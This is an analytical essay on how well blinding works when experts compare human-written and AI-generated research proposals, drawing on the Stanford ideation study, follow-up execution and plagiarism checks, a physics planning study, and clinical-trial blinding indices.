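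The precision of this result depends on the number of guesses. If the judges got 10 of 20 guesses right, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy would run from about 27% to 73%, so they might still be able to identify the source 70% of the time. If half the guesses were right in a larger sample, the interval would be about 40% to 60% with 100 guesses and 45% to 55% with 400. The uncertainty could be larger if each judge made several guesses, because one person's guesses tend to share the same mistakes.

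Very different patterns of guessing can also produce an accuracy of 50%. If half the ideas were AI-generated, a judge who labelled every idea "AI" would be right exactly half the time. This could easily happen when a language model has edited all the ideas. Reviewers who believed every idea was AI-generated would still score the two sources fairly against each other, but they might give both lower scores than they would otherwise. Reporting the judges' accuracy separately for human and AI ideas would have shown whether they labelled most ideas "AI".

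If the blinding failed for some reviewers, it could have biased the novelty result in either direction. In most experiments with labels, people favour text they believe a human wrote. If these reviewers did the same, the study underestimated the AI ideas' lead in novelty. But reviewers might also expect AI to produce strange ideas and read strangeness as novelty, which would have increased the lead. Asking reviewers to guess the source of each idea would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

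### An AI editor for human ideas

The language model used to hide the source of the ideas probably changed the human ideas more, since the AI ideas were already in a language model's prose. For example, the human proposal "Modular Calibration for Long-form Answers", as printed in the paper, contains the phrase "thereby enhancing both performance and efficiency". That sounds more like a language model than a PhD student, although this can't be confirmed without the original draft.

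Editing the human proposals towards an AI style could have raised or lowered their scores. Fixing their grammar presumably helped. In Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, readers who didn't know the source rated human abstracts as clearer after AI editing. But a researcher's informal explanation of why a problem is interesting may be part of what makes a proposal exciting, and the Stanford team prompted the model to make such passages formal. Researchers could test the effect by having one group of reviewers score the original human ideas and another group score the edited versions.

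Si responds to concerns about style by saying that the team used the same prompt for every idea and allowed only minor paraphrasing. These steps address differences in tone, but not wording that makes an idea sound more original than it is. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution raised that possibility, Si agreed that some novel-sounding words might have remained in the AI ideas and that the team had not ruled this out. The team planned to analyse the word choices, but Si thought only carrying out the ideas could settle the matter.

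I find this the most serious of the concerns about style, since novelty is the one criterion on which Claude's picks clearly won.

 

### People with more than one role

The paper reports what each author expected beforehand. Yang and Hashimoto predicted no difference, and Si predicted that the AI would do better. Si also chose one of the three sets of ideas and checked the rewritten human proposals, knowing the source in both cases.

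Choosing the ideas is the smaller problem. That set was meant to estimate how good the AI system's best ideas were, and Si chose them without looking at Claude's ranking. But its scores reflect the combined work of an AI system and an expert. This matters most for the overall score, where only Si's picks ever scored significantly higher than the human ideas (5.34 against 4.68, p = 0.04 with each review counted separately). The novelty result doesn't depend on Si's choices, because it also holds for Claude's picks.

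The content check is harder to defend. If the language model had dropped a useful detail from a human proposal and Si had missed it, the proposal would have scored lower because of the model's mistake. There is no sign that this happened, but a second person with no stake in the result could have compared the versions. The paper describes a check of only the human ideas, which wouldn't have caught a rewrite that made a vague AI idea more precise.

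Twenty-four of the 79 reviewers had also written ideas for the study. They were competing for $1,000 bonuses that depended on reviewers' scores, so they had a financial reason to mark down other people's ideas. Si and colleagues made sure that nobody reviewed their own idea, but writers could still have reviewed their rivals' ideas. This would have biased the comparison between human and AI ideas only if they singled out the human ideas, which they would first have had to recognise. The small source-guess test is therefore relevant here too. Repeating the analysis without these 24 reviewers would be a simple way to check for this bias.

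### One idea each against thousands

The largest difference between the two sides was in how their ideas were selected, which was unrelated to blinding. The AI system wrote about 28,000 seed ideas across the seven topics, and reviewers saw 49 that were top-ranked by Claude, or roughly one in 570. The 49 human writers submitted one idea each. Of these writers, 37 came up with theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. Reviewers were therefore comparing the AI ideas Claude ranked highest with fairly ordinary ideas from the researchers.

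Whether that is unfair depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to use such a system cares about its final ideas, and generating thousands is a normal way to use a machine. Si estimated that each non-duplicate idea cost a couple of dollars, while each human writer received $300. But the result doesn't show that a typical idea from Claude was more novel than one from a researcher, because reviewers never saw typical ideas from Claude.

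In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a survey of the field, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly treat the study as a comparison between two particular ways of generating and selecting ideas. They recommend that such studies report how much generation and selection went into each side. A more even design could ask every researcher for ten ideas and have an expert pick the best.

Si and colleagues proposed another solution, comparing AI ideas with papers accepted at a leading conference. They generated ideas on 23 topics in July 2024, before the conference released its papers, and publicly recorded their analysis plan.

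Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *IdeaTaste*. They gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared their proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. Blinded expert reviewers rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap on presentation and the largest on expected success. The six models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so this study didn't test the strongest AI either. But all six were newer than the model used at Stanford, and tougher human competition may explain much of the difference in results. Researchers had chosen to pursue and publish the ideas in the 2026 papers, while most of the Stanford writers came up with theirs within the ten days they were given.

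## Carrying out the ideas and checking them for copying

Blinding removes the label effect, but reviewers are still judging only a document. Persuasive writing can make an ordinary idea sound original. A method can look workable because nobody has tried it, or new because the reviewer hasn't read the paper it resembles. Hiding the source doesn't prevent these mistakes, and if they raise scores more for one side, even a perfectly blinded comparison between human and AI ideas will be biased.

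Researchers have checked the Stanford study for these problems in two ways. Si and colleagues (2025) had people carry out some of the ideas and compared the results with the original blind scores. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked experts to search AI-written proposals and papers for methods taken from earlier work.

### How researchers carried out the ideas

Researchers finished carrying out 43 ideas, 19 written by humans and 24 by the AI system. Each researcher named the topics they preferred and received a random idea on one of them, without being told its source. This gave them work they understood but stopped them from picking the most promising ideas. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper of at least four pages. 58 reviewers, also blind to the source, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews, or four to five per project.

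Few people have tested ideas this way because it is expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 for a typical project before computing costs. Earlier teams had usually carried out only one or two AI ideas. In 2025, Si and colleagues considered coding agents too unreliable to do the work instead. Agents have since become much better at long software tasks, so organisers may soon be able to afford a trial run of every proposal in fields where experiments need only code.

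Sixty-six researchers joined the study, and 23 didn't finish. The organisers stopped one project because the idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent parts of the method. According to the paper, the other 22 left for personal reasons. Losing a third of the participants could still bias the comparison if people were quicker to give up on weak ideas and one source had more of them. If the AI system had more, its finished projects would represent its better ideas, and the study would make AI ideas look better than they were.

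Researchers could change the details of an experiment but not the proposed method. They listed the changes they wanted, and the organisers checked each list. Human ideas had an average of 2.9 changes and AI ideas 3.1. Researchers more often had to replace the datasets and metrics in AI ideas, while human ideas more often lacked details of the prompts.

Six AI ideas, and no human ones, called for people to judge the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", for example, proposed recruiting native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers. A reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution. In the finished project a language model did the rating, and a reviewer complained that nobody had checked the answers by hand. It seems fair to count this against the idea, since the brief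 asked for projects that could be done in three months. But when Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, their conclusions stayed the same.

The researchers with human ideas worked an average of 113 hours, compared with 94 for those with AI ideas, but the latter knew their topics slightly better. If grand names such as "Empathetic Cascading Networks" revealed that some ideas came from AI, the researchers may have put less effort into them. The reviews show no sign of this, since reviewers gave the two groups almost the same scores for faithfulness to the original idea and identical average scores for code quality.

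### Scores before and after

Reviewers scored the 43 ideas out of 10, first as proposals and later as finished projects. These are the averages, with each idea counted once:

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness (expected, then actual) | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
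| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

As proposals, the AI ideas had a statistically significant lead on all four criteria. As finished projects, they were behind on all four.

Reviewers may be stricter with papers than with proposals, which could explain why the human ideas' overall score fell by 0.63 points while their other scores hardly changed. A stricter standard should lower the scores of both human and AI ideas, so the fairest comparison is between the two drops. The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points more than the human ideas' scores, depending on the criterion, and the difference was significant on all four criteria (p = 0.025 for novelty and below 0.005 for the rest).

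The final gap between human and AI ideas is less certain. If you treat the 181 reviews as separate data points, the human ideas scored significantly higher on every measure except novelty. But reviews of the same project aren't independent. When a method fails, all four or five reviewers see the same bad results, so counting each review separately exaggerates the evidence. With each project counted once, none of the final gaps was significant. Si and colleagues accept that they could not confirm their registered hypothesis that human and AI ideas would score differently after execution.

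The results from the same 43 projects are clear for the drops in score but unclear for the final scores. Si and colleagues explain that ideas vary a lot in quality, and that comparing each idea with itself removes this variation. That works when good proposals tend to become good projects, because the idea's quality is then part of both scores and cancels out. But the scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, so subtracting one from the other can't have removed much variation and may have added some.

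A simpler explanation is that the difference between the drops is bigger than the difference between the final scores. On effectiveness, the AI ideas started 1.17 points ahead of the human ideas and finished 0.66 behind, so they dropped 1.83 points more. With 43 projects, a difference of 0.66 is much harder to detect than one of 1.83. The study is therefore good evidence that blind reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

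The swing of 1.83 points is probably too large, because the ideas that researchers carried out were not quite typical. As proposals, the 24 AI ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the 2024 study. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.13 for all 49. With so few reviews for each proposal, an unusually high score is partly luck, and new reviewers would probably have given a lower one even if nobody had run an experiment. With the full 2024 averages, the AI ideas' starting lead shrinks to about 0.4 points and the swing to about 1 point. The significance test allows for this kind of luck, but the size of the drop is less certain. The novelty scores don't have this problem, because the ideas carried out had scored close to the 2024 averages.

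### What reviewers noticed only after execution

Reviewers of the proposals often gave credit for results that didn't exist yet. One wrote that an AI idea for reducing social bias was "pretty hard to predict" but would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Another thought "Adaptive Confidence-Guided Prompting" would be exciting enough to publish if it brought significant improvements. It's reasonable to judge a plan this way, but the score doesn't show that the judgment depended on good results.

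Almost every reviewer considered the results once they were available, and one gave "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low overall score because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also became stricter about how the researchers had tested the methods. They objected that "Temporal Bias Decay Simulation" used different metrics from other work, that "Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting" was compared only with the simplest alternatives, and that "Adaptive Contextual Pruning" needed too much computing. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked problems such as missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements.

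Reviewers could have caught some of these faults earlier, because a proposal normally says what a method will be compared with and roughly how it will run. A review form could include questions about which comparisons are missing and what the experiments will cost. Answering them would take far fewer resources than running the project, although the answers wouldn't show whether the method works.

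Among eight examples that Si and colleagues picked at random, the best AI idea scored nearly as high as the best human idea. Overall scores ranged from 2.3 to 5.0 for the AI ideas and from 3.0 to 5.3 for the human ideas. "Adaptive Contextual Pruning", the idea a reviewer had called expensive, scored 5.0.

For a funder choosing between individual proposals, the weak correlation may matter more than the averages. A proposal's blind score barely predicted how the project would turn out, and AI ideas that were rated more exciting as proposals tended to be rated less exciting as projects. The low reviewer agreement in the 2024 study must be part of the reason. More reviewers for each proposal would help with that, but not if they were all impressed by the same untested claim.

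Like the 2024 scores, these results cover only prompting research and one older model. Si and colleagues note that the results might differ for ideas that need large-scale data collection or model training.

### Why did the AI ideas lose novelty?

The AI ideas lost about a point for novelty, while the human ideas lost almost nothing. This fall is harder to explain than the fall in effectiveness, because an experiment can show that a method doesn't work but can't make it less new.

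The AI system's wording may have made its ideas sound more original than they were. Reviewers of the finished projects read papers by human researchers, who had spent weeks with the method and had to describe what it did in practice. Si had said in 2024 that carrying out the ideas was the way to settle whether novel-sounding words had raised their scores, and this result is what you would expect if they had.

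Disappointing results could have had the same effect, though. A reviewer who has just read that a method failed may rate everything else about it lower, including its originality. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have people rewrite the AI proposals in their own words, without running any experiments, and give them to new blind reviewers. If novelty scores fell by a point again, the wording would be the cause.

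Some of the methods may also have existed already. Someone who spends three months on a method, or reviews a paper that compares it with others, is more likely to come across an earlier version than someone who reads a proposal for half an hour.

### Searching AI proposals for borrowed methods

Gupta and Pruthi, of the Indian Institute of Science, looked for such earlier versions directly. They had 13 experts examine 50 AI-written documents. Thirty-six were new proposals they generated with the Stanford system, three on each of 12 topics. Four were examples that the Stanford team had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that takes a general topic and produces a finished paper.

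These experts knew that an AI system had written every document, so their review was not blind to the source. They were instructed to presume that the system had copied something and to look for the original. Gupta and Pruthi compare this to looking for bugs in software, where people find more if they assume there are some. The experts often spent more than an hour on one document. They counted only papers available by April 2024, when Claude's training data ended.

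They graded each document by how closely its method matched earlier work. The numbers below include claims that nobody could confirm:

| Score | Meaning | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step by step | 9 |
| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier papers without credit | 9 |
| 3 | Similar to existing methods, but with no exact match | 16 |
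| 2 | Slight resemblance, mostly new | 14 |
| 1 | Completely original | 2 |

Gupta and Pruthi count a score of 4 or 5 as plagiarism. When an expert gave one of these scores, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier paper's authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed. The authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors in another six cases, and including these raises the share to 36%. Of the Stanford team's four published examples, one scored 5 and another 4.

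"Plagiarism" may be the wrong word for some of these cases. A close match doesn't show whether the model reproduced a paper from its training data or arrived at the same method independently, and the Stanford system was instructed not to copy the papers it retrieved. This distinction makes no difference to a reviewer scoring novelty, because the method isn't new either way, but it does matter for credit. Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a commentary that holds scientists who use AI responsible for proper attribution. By that standard, whoever submits an AI-written proposal has to look for its precedents, whether or not the model copied them.

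### How reliable is the 24%?

With only 50 documents, the 95% confidence interval for 12 cases is wide, from about 14% to 37%. It accounts only for chance, not for any bias in how the experts worked.

The paper's peer reviewers thought that telling experts to presume copying might lead them to see it where there was none. Gupta and Pruthi replied that the researchers whose work had allegedly been copied had checked the claims. These researchers were more cautious than the experts, although they might have seemed likely to agree that a machine had stolen their method. The paper's figures imply that they gave a verdict on 18 documents. They lowered the score for ten, six of which fell below the threshold for plagiarism. The check therefore worked, but it also showed that a third of the expert claims they assessed did not hold up. If the same share of the six unanswered claims were wrong, the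 number of plagiarised documents would be about 16, or 32%.

Another objection was that only one expert had rated each of the 36 new proposals. Experts also chose which three of five proposals to examine, and might have picked those that looked familiar. Gupta, the first author, was one of the 13 experts and had found heavy overlap in six of ten published examples before the main study began. Gupta and Pruthi argue that 24% is a lower bound, because more experts would have found more copying. A second expert might have found copying that the first one missed, but might also have rejected some of the cases that the first one counted as copying.

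Nobody searched human proposals in the same way, which is the most important gap. Researchers reuse each other's methods too, and without a human comparison there is no way to tell whether 24% is unusual. When a peer reviewer raised this, Gupta and Pruthi used a language model to find complaints about copying in old reviews of 990 human-written papers from four conferences. The rate of serious complaints ranged from 0.8% to 6.3%.

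This comparison is weak evidence. The conference reviewers weren't looking for copying, and Gupta and Pruthi's main point is that experts who aren't looking for it miss it. The human rate is therefore bound to be too low, by an unknown amount. The human researchers had also worked on their papers for months, which gave them time to find and cite earlier versions of their ideas, while most of the AI documents were proposals straight from the system.

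For the same reason, the study doesn't overturn the Stanford result that reviewers found AI ideas more novel than human ones. It shows that some of the AI ideas probably deserved lower scores, but a similar search might have lowered the human scores too. The reviewers had already described many of the human ideas as small changes to known methods. A fair test would mix human and AI proposals, hide their source, and ask experts to presume copying in all of them.

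### Automatic checks

The Stanford system checked novelty by searching an academic database for up to 100 related papers, picking the ten most similar, and using Claude to compare each one with the proposal. It rejected very few proposals. The AI Scientist also discards ideas that fail its novelty check, according to Scientific American, so all 50 documents came from systems that check for novelty.

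Gupta and Pruthi made 480 deliberately copied proposals to find out why such checks fail. They used GPT-4o to disguise the method of one published paper in each, after Claude refused. They then tested language models with and without a database search, and tried a smaller sample on OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, and on Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that many universities use. None reliably detected the copying unless it was given the original paper. The main difficulty was finding that paper among millions. These cases should have been easier than real ones, because each proposal had a single source and made no attempt at originality. Newer models may search better than those from 2024, so the test would be worth repeating.

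Blinding can make this kind of copying even harder to find. Text-matching tools need shared wording, and style normalisation may remove whatever wording the proposal still shared with the original paper. Organisers could avoid the problem by checking proposals before rewriting them. They could have someone outside the panel search for precedents to every proposal, human or AI, and give reviewers the closest papers along with the blinded text. Reviewers could then judge how much of a proposal was new without knowing who or what had written it.

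## Physics project plans whose reviewers guessed the source

Liu and colleagues had the same four reviewers score 32 physics project plans and guess their source. The guesses make it possible to estimate how much the reviewers' suspicions about the source could have affected their scores. At Stanford, different people did the scoring and the guessing.

The plans covered eight projects, ranging from theories of the early universe to cutting an anti-reflective surface into ceramics with a laser. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who already worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan. Students who didn't work on the topic gave the same title, background and goal to the mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and kept each system's first output.

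All the plans had the same four headings and described the method in under 300 words. The only edit to their wording was a grammar check of the human-written plans by ChatGPT. The reviewers were faculty members or senior postdocs who knew enough physics to judge the plans but weren't necessarily specialists in each topic, much like a typical grant panel. They guessed whether each plan was "human" or "AI", then scored it from 1 to 5 for clarity, methods, resources and feasibility.

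### How often the guesses were right

The reviewers recognised 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. Across four reviewers and 32 plans, those percentages correspond to these numbers of guesses:

| | Guessed "AI" | Guessed "human" |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written plans | 76 | 20 |
| Human-written plans | 9 | 23 |

Overall, 77% of the reviewers' guesses were right. Answering "AI" every time would have scored 75%, because three-quarters of the plans were AI-written, so the separate rates for AI and human plans are more informative. Reviewers guessed "AI" for 79% of the AI plans but only 28% of the human plans. These rates would be about equal if reviewers couldn't tell the difference.

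There are also few guesses about human plans, because there were three AI plans for every human one. With 23 of 32 guesses correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 55% to 84%. That interval is too narrow, because the 32 guesses concern only eight plans, and an obvious clue in one plan could lead to four correct guesses.

Reviewers were right 89% of the time when they guessed "AI" but only 53% of the time when they guessed "human", so 47% of the plans they attributed to people were AI-generated.

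Nobody told the reviewers the ratio, but they could have worked out some of it. Every plan used the expert's title word for word, so anyone reading the full set could see that the plans came in fours and look for the one that differed from the other three. Showing each reviewer only one plan per project would have prevented this, but it would have required more reviewers.

Individual reviewers correctly guessed the source of 19 to 28 of the 32 plans (59% to 88%). Some of that spread may come from experience with chatbots. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI. Frequent users of language models did very well without any training, and a majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one article. A one-page plan gives a reader less evidence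 than an article. But if experience matters this much, testing whether a few outside judges can guess the source is a poor way to predict what a particular panel can detect.

### What gave the plans away

Reviewers suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", followed a tight five-step structure, cited nothing, or had unrealistic or round-number timelines. Irrelevant methods and machine-learning buzzwords also raised suspicion. They suspected a human when the writer cited papers by author and year, used odd jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs", wrote "we", or kept the project modest. Mentioning an instrument such as LiteBIRD, a planned satellite, suggested that the writer was an insider at a particular institute.

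Some of these cues did not distinguish AI plans from human ones. Liu and colleagues reprint all four plans for a project on what drove the rapid expansion of the early universe. All four have five steps, and ChatGPT's mentions LiteBIRD. Reviewers also treated a tacked-on step using a language model as a sign of AI, although the human expert who wrote the goal for the laser project had suggested there using language models "where useful". Reviewers often disagreed about whether the same feature suggested a human or an AI.

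The reprinted plans contain a much better clue than their style. The human plan calls the project an "internship" and allows 12 to 16 weeks, while the AI plans take 12, 15 and 20 months. The shared title, background and goal don't mention an internship or a deadline, so the human writer apparently had information that the AI systems lacked.

Neither a grammar check nor heavier rewriting can fix this, because a timeline is part of the content. Organisers have to give every writer the same duration, budget and equipment before anyone starts writing. This would also make the scoring fairer, because feasibility was one of the four criteria and the AI systems had to invent a suitable length for the project.

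Citations could be handled the same way, by asking all writers to include them or all writers to leave them out. Rewriting every plan, as Si and colleagues did with their ideas, would probably have removed "we" and some of the jargon, though some traces of the source survive even rewriting.

The reviewers listed self-citation as a cue, but they could only have spotted it if they had some idea who the writers were. The reviewers were co-authors of the paper, and nine of its 21 authors share an institute in Japan. If the human writers came from the same circle, a reviewer may have recognised a colleague's project. That is worse than recognising a human style, because the reviewer's opinion of the colleague then affects the review. Co-authors also have a stake in the result and would find it hard to stay ignorant of the design. Outside reviewers would have avoided these problems.

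### Nearly equal scores

The human reviewers gave the two kinds of plan almost the same average score:

| Criterion | Human-written plans | AI-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 3.69 | 3.77 |
| Methods | 3.72 | 3.46 |
| Resources and tools | 3.38 | 3.55 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risk | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| Overall | 3.52 | 3.51 |

Averaging the AI scores hides larger differences between systems. DeepSeek's plans averaged 3.74, Claude's 3.52 and ChatGPT's 3.25. A study using only DeepSeek would have found AI ahead by 0.22 points, and one using only ChatGPT would have found it behind by 0.27.

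The human average is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.0 to 4.0, because the eight human plans' scores varied so much. The weakest plan, on the surroundings of merging black holes, scored 2.4, and without it the human average would be about 3.7. Reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects.

Liu and colleagues found that the AI plans' lead was largest where the human plan was weak, with a correlation of −0.95 between the lead and the human plan's score. This is less striking than it looks because the lead is the AI score minus the human score, so a low human score automatically makes the lead bigger. If human and AI scores were unrelated, and individual plans from both sources varied equally, the expected correlation would still be about −0.87.

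### How far the guesses could distort the comparison

Equal scores from a panel that often knew the source could mean that the plans were equally good. They could also mean that the plans from one source were better and the reviewers marked them down. A simple model shows how large that markdown could be.

Bang (2016), in *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios*, treats the observed outcome in a clinical trial as the true outcome plus a shift that depends on what the participant believes about their treatment. When this model is applied to proposals, a plan's score is what it would get from a reviewer who believed a human wrote it, plus a shift, d, if the reviewer believes an AI wrote it. A negative d means that believing an AI wrote the plan lowers its score.

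Reviewers believed that 79% of the AI plans were AI-written, so the average AI plan's score shifts by 0.79d. They believed the same of 28% of the human plans, so the average human plan's score shifts by 0.28d. Subtracting one from the other gives the distortion:

measured AI lead = real AI lead + (0.79 − 0.28) × d = real AI lead + 0.51d

Suppose reviewers score a plan half a point lower when they believe AI wrote it (d = −0.5). The AI plans then lose an average of 0.40 points, and the human plans, which reviewers sometimes mistook for AI, lose 0.14. This lowers the AI plans by about 0.26 points relative to the human plans. The AI plans' measured lead was −0.01 points, so the bias would have hidden a real lead of about 0.25. If reviewers instead scored plans they believed were AI-written half a point higher, the AI plans would really be about 0.27 points worse than the human plans.

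Half a point is a big penalty on this scale, roughly the standard deviation of the plans' average scores. The experiments with creative writing found an average penalty of 0.24 standard deviations. If individual scores had a standard deviation of one point, a penalty of that size would make d about −0.24 and the distortion about −0.12. This error would matter less here than the uncertainty from having only eight human plans, but recruiting more writers would reduce only the uncertainty.

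The reviewers guessed each plan's source before scoring it, which may have made d larger than it would be on an ordinary blind panel. Liu and colleagues could have checked this by asking two of the four reviewers to score first, although with so few people they could have detected only a large effect.

The formula also assumes that d is the same for every reviewer. If the reviewers who were best at spotting AI plans also disliked them most, the distortion would be greater than 0.51 times the average d. This is plausible because someone who reads a lot of chatbot prose may be both good at recognising it and tired of it.

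### Blinding indices from clinical trials

Clinical trials face the same problem when patients or doctors work out who received the real treatment, and statisticians have developed blinding indices to measure it. Bang's blinding index is the share of correct guesses in a group minus the share of wrong ones, with "don't know" answers counted in the total. A score of 0 means right and wrong guesses balance, 1 means everyone guessed correctly, and −1 means everyone guessed wrongly.

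In the physics study, the index is 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58 for the AI plans and 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44 for the human plans. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, give 0.2 as a rough limit for successful blinding, or 0.3 as a more lenient one. Both physics values are above 0.3, so the blinding fails even by the more lenient limit.

Blinding worked far better in two medical studies that compared AI with people. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), cardiologists checked estimates of how well a heart was pumping, made either by an AI system or by sonographers, the specialists who carry out ultrasound scans. They guessed the source after finishing each case, and the index was 0.088 for the AI group and 0.075 for the sonographers. In *Deep learning approach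 for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), senior radiologists reviewed material on newborns' brains from an AI system or from junior colleagues. They guessed first, as the physics reviewers did, and the index was 0.007 for AI and −0.031 for the junior radiologists.

Over 40% of the answers in both studies were "don't know", which pulls Bang's index towards zero. The physics reviewers couldn't give that answer. But dropping the "don't know" answers from He and colleagues' data raises the indices only to about 0.13 and 0.16. A likelier explanation is that it is much harder to tell who traced an outline around a heart than who wrote a page of prose. He and colleagues also made the AI's work resemble a person's from the start by having it trace one heartbeat per scan, as busy human laboratories do, although it could have traced them all.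 Organisers of a proposal study could similarly match the AI plans to the length, level of detail and number of citations typical of human plans.

Bang's index is hard to interpret when the groups are unequal, as Bang acknowledges. If a reviewer learned that three-quarters of the plans were AI-written and labeled a random three-quarters of them "AI" without reading any, the index would be 0.5 for the AI plans and −0.5 for the human plans. The 0.58 in the physics study would therefore mean little by itself, but both indices are well above zero, which is evidence that blinding failed.

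Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, propose a measure that works for any ratio. Here it is the share of AI plans guessed to be AI minus the share of human plans guessed to be AI, or 0.79 − 0.28 = 0.51. This number also multiplies d in the formula above, so about half of any penalty for AI still reached the comparison despite the blinding. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.65, using the method that Petroff and colleagues recommend and treating all 128 guesses as independent. The same index for He and colleagues' trial is 0.14.

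A score of zero on this index doesn't require people to be unsure. Petroff and colleagues describe an acupuncture trial in which 33 of the 44 patients who had the real treatment, and 36 of the 45 who had a sham, believed they'd had the real one. They count this as successful blinding, because the belief didn't depend on the treatment.

### Why the scores don't reveal the penalty

A plan's quality affects whether reviewers guess "AI" or "human", so comparing the scores they gave under each guess is not a reliable way to estimate d. Reviewers took nonsensical methods and unrealistic timelines as signs of AI, and both are reasons to give a low score whoever wrote the plan. The two sets of scores would therefore differ even if the reviewers had no bias. The error can also go the other way, since a reviewer who finds a plan "too clean" may guess "AI" and give it a high score for clarity.

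Comparing reviewers who read the same plan doesn't solve this. One reviewer may notice that a method can't work, mark the plan down and guess "AI", while another misses the problem and does neither.

A fertility trial shows how misleading such a comparison can be. In *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026) studied women who had either a procedure that takes a sample of the womb's lining or a sham version. The procedure had no detectable effect on pregnancy. Among women who guessed at the end of the trial, 14 of the 58 who believed they'd had the real procedure were pregnant, compared with one of the 50 who believed they'd had the sham. It is much more likely that becoming pregnant led women to conclude they'd had the real procedure than that believing this made them more likely to become pregnant.

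Trial researchers can reduce this problem by asking for guesses early, before patients know their outcomes. That doesn't help with proposals, because reviewers get clues to a plan's source from the same text they use to judge its quality.

Statistical corrections have the same weakness. Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues resample a trial's data so that only half of the guesses are correct, as expected under perfect blinding (*The difference between 'placebo group' and 'placebo control'*, 2023). They tried this on a trial of tiny doses of psychedelic drugs, in which participants had guessed their treatment correctly 72% of the time. Of five apparent benefits, only an increase in energy remained significant, and it shrank by about 40%. They warn that the correction works only if beliefs affect outcomes and not the reverse. If outcomes affect beliefs, it can hide a real benefit.

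For the physics plans, a correction like this would give more weight to AI plans that reviewers mistook for human. Those plans are probably not typical of AI plans. They may have passed for human because they had sensible timelines and well-chosen methods, so the extra weight would make AI look better than it is.

The guesses are still worth collecting because, although they can't provide d, they provide the 0.51, which limits how much of any bias could have affected the comparison. Asking reviewers for their reasons, as Liu and colleagues did, also helps. A guess based on the word "donuts" has little to do with quality, so scores that follow such guesses are better evidence of bias than scores that follow guesses based on a complaint about the timeline.

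### AI reviewers of the same plans

Liu and colleagues also gave the plans to two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, which identified the source of all 32 correctly. Claude gave the AI plans an average of 4.47 and the human plans 3.59, while ChatGPT gave them 4.41 and 3.47. Both preferred the AI plans in all eight projects, with the largest gap on clarity, and neither favoured plans from its own maker. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a similar preference among finished papers, with AI-written ones winning 66% of head-to-head comparisons. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully AI-generated reviews gave higher scores than human reviews did to papers at every level of quality. Such general leniency can't explain the physics result, because the AI reviewers scored the human plans about the same as the human panel did. If the AI plans were really better and the human panel's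 bias hid it, the formula above would require a penalty of about 1.8 points on a five-point scale. It is far more likely that the AI reviewers prefer AI-style plans and the human reviewers don't.

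## Traces of the source that survive rewriting

Style normalisation changes a proposal's wording, but a reviewer can also infer the source from the plan itself. If AI systems favour certain kinds of method, a reviewer who knows this could recognise their plans however they are worded. Rewriting cannot prevent this without changing the idea the reviewer has to judge.

Blinding therefore can't be perfect, even in principle, if people and AI systems tend to have different ideas. How close it can get depends on where the clues are. They can be in a proposal's wording, structure or choice of content, or in repetition across a batch of proposals.

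### Recognising where an idea came from

A classifier trained on ordinary human and AI texts will mostly learn their style. Chen and colleagues avoided this by training theirs on GPT-4.1's descriptions of human and AI research methods. They paired human and AI methods that addressed the same question, so neither style nor topic could reveal the source.

The classifier, a small open model called Qwen3-14B, then had to work out which of the 70 student proposals came from teams working with AI. It had never seen a student proposal. Chen and colleagues gave it two versions of each text, "pre-unified" and "unified". The paper doesn't define these terms, but "unified" presumably means that a language model had rewritten the proposals into one style. The table shows how often each model was right:

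| Model | Pre-unified text | Unified text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B without training | 64.3% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4.1 without training | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-14B with training | 67.1% | 65.7% |

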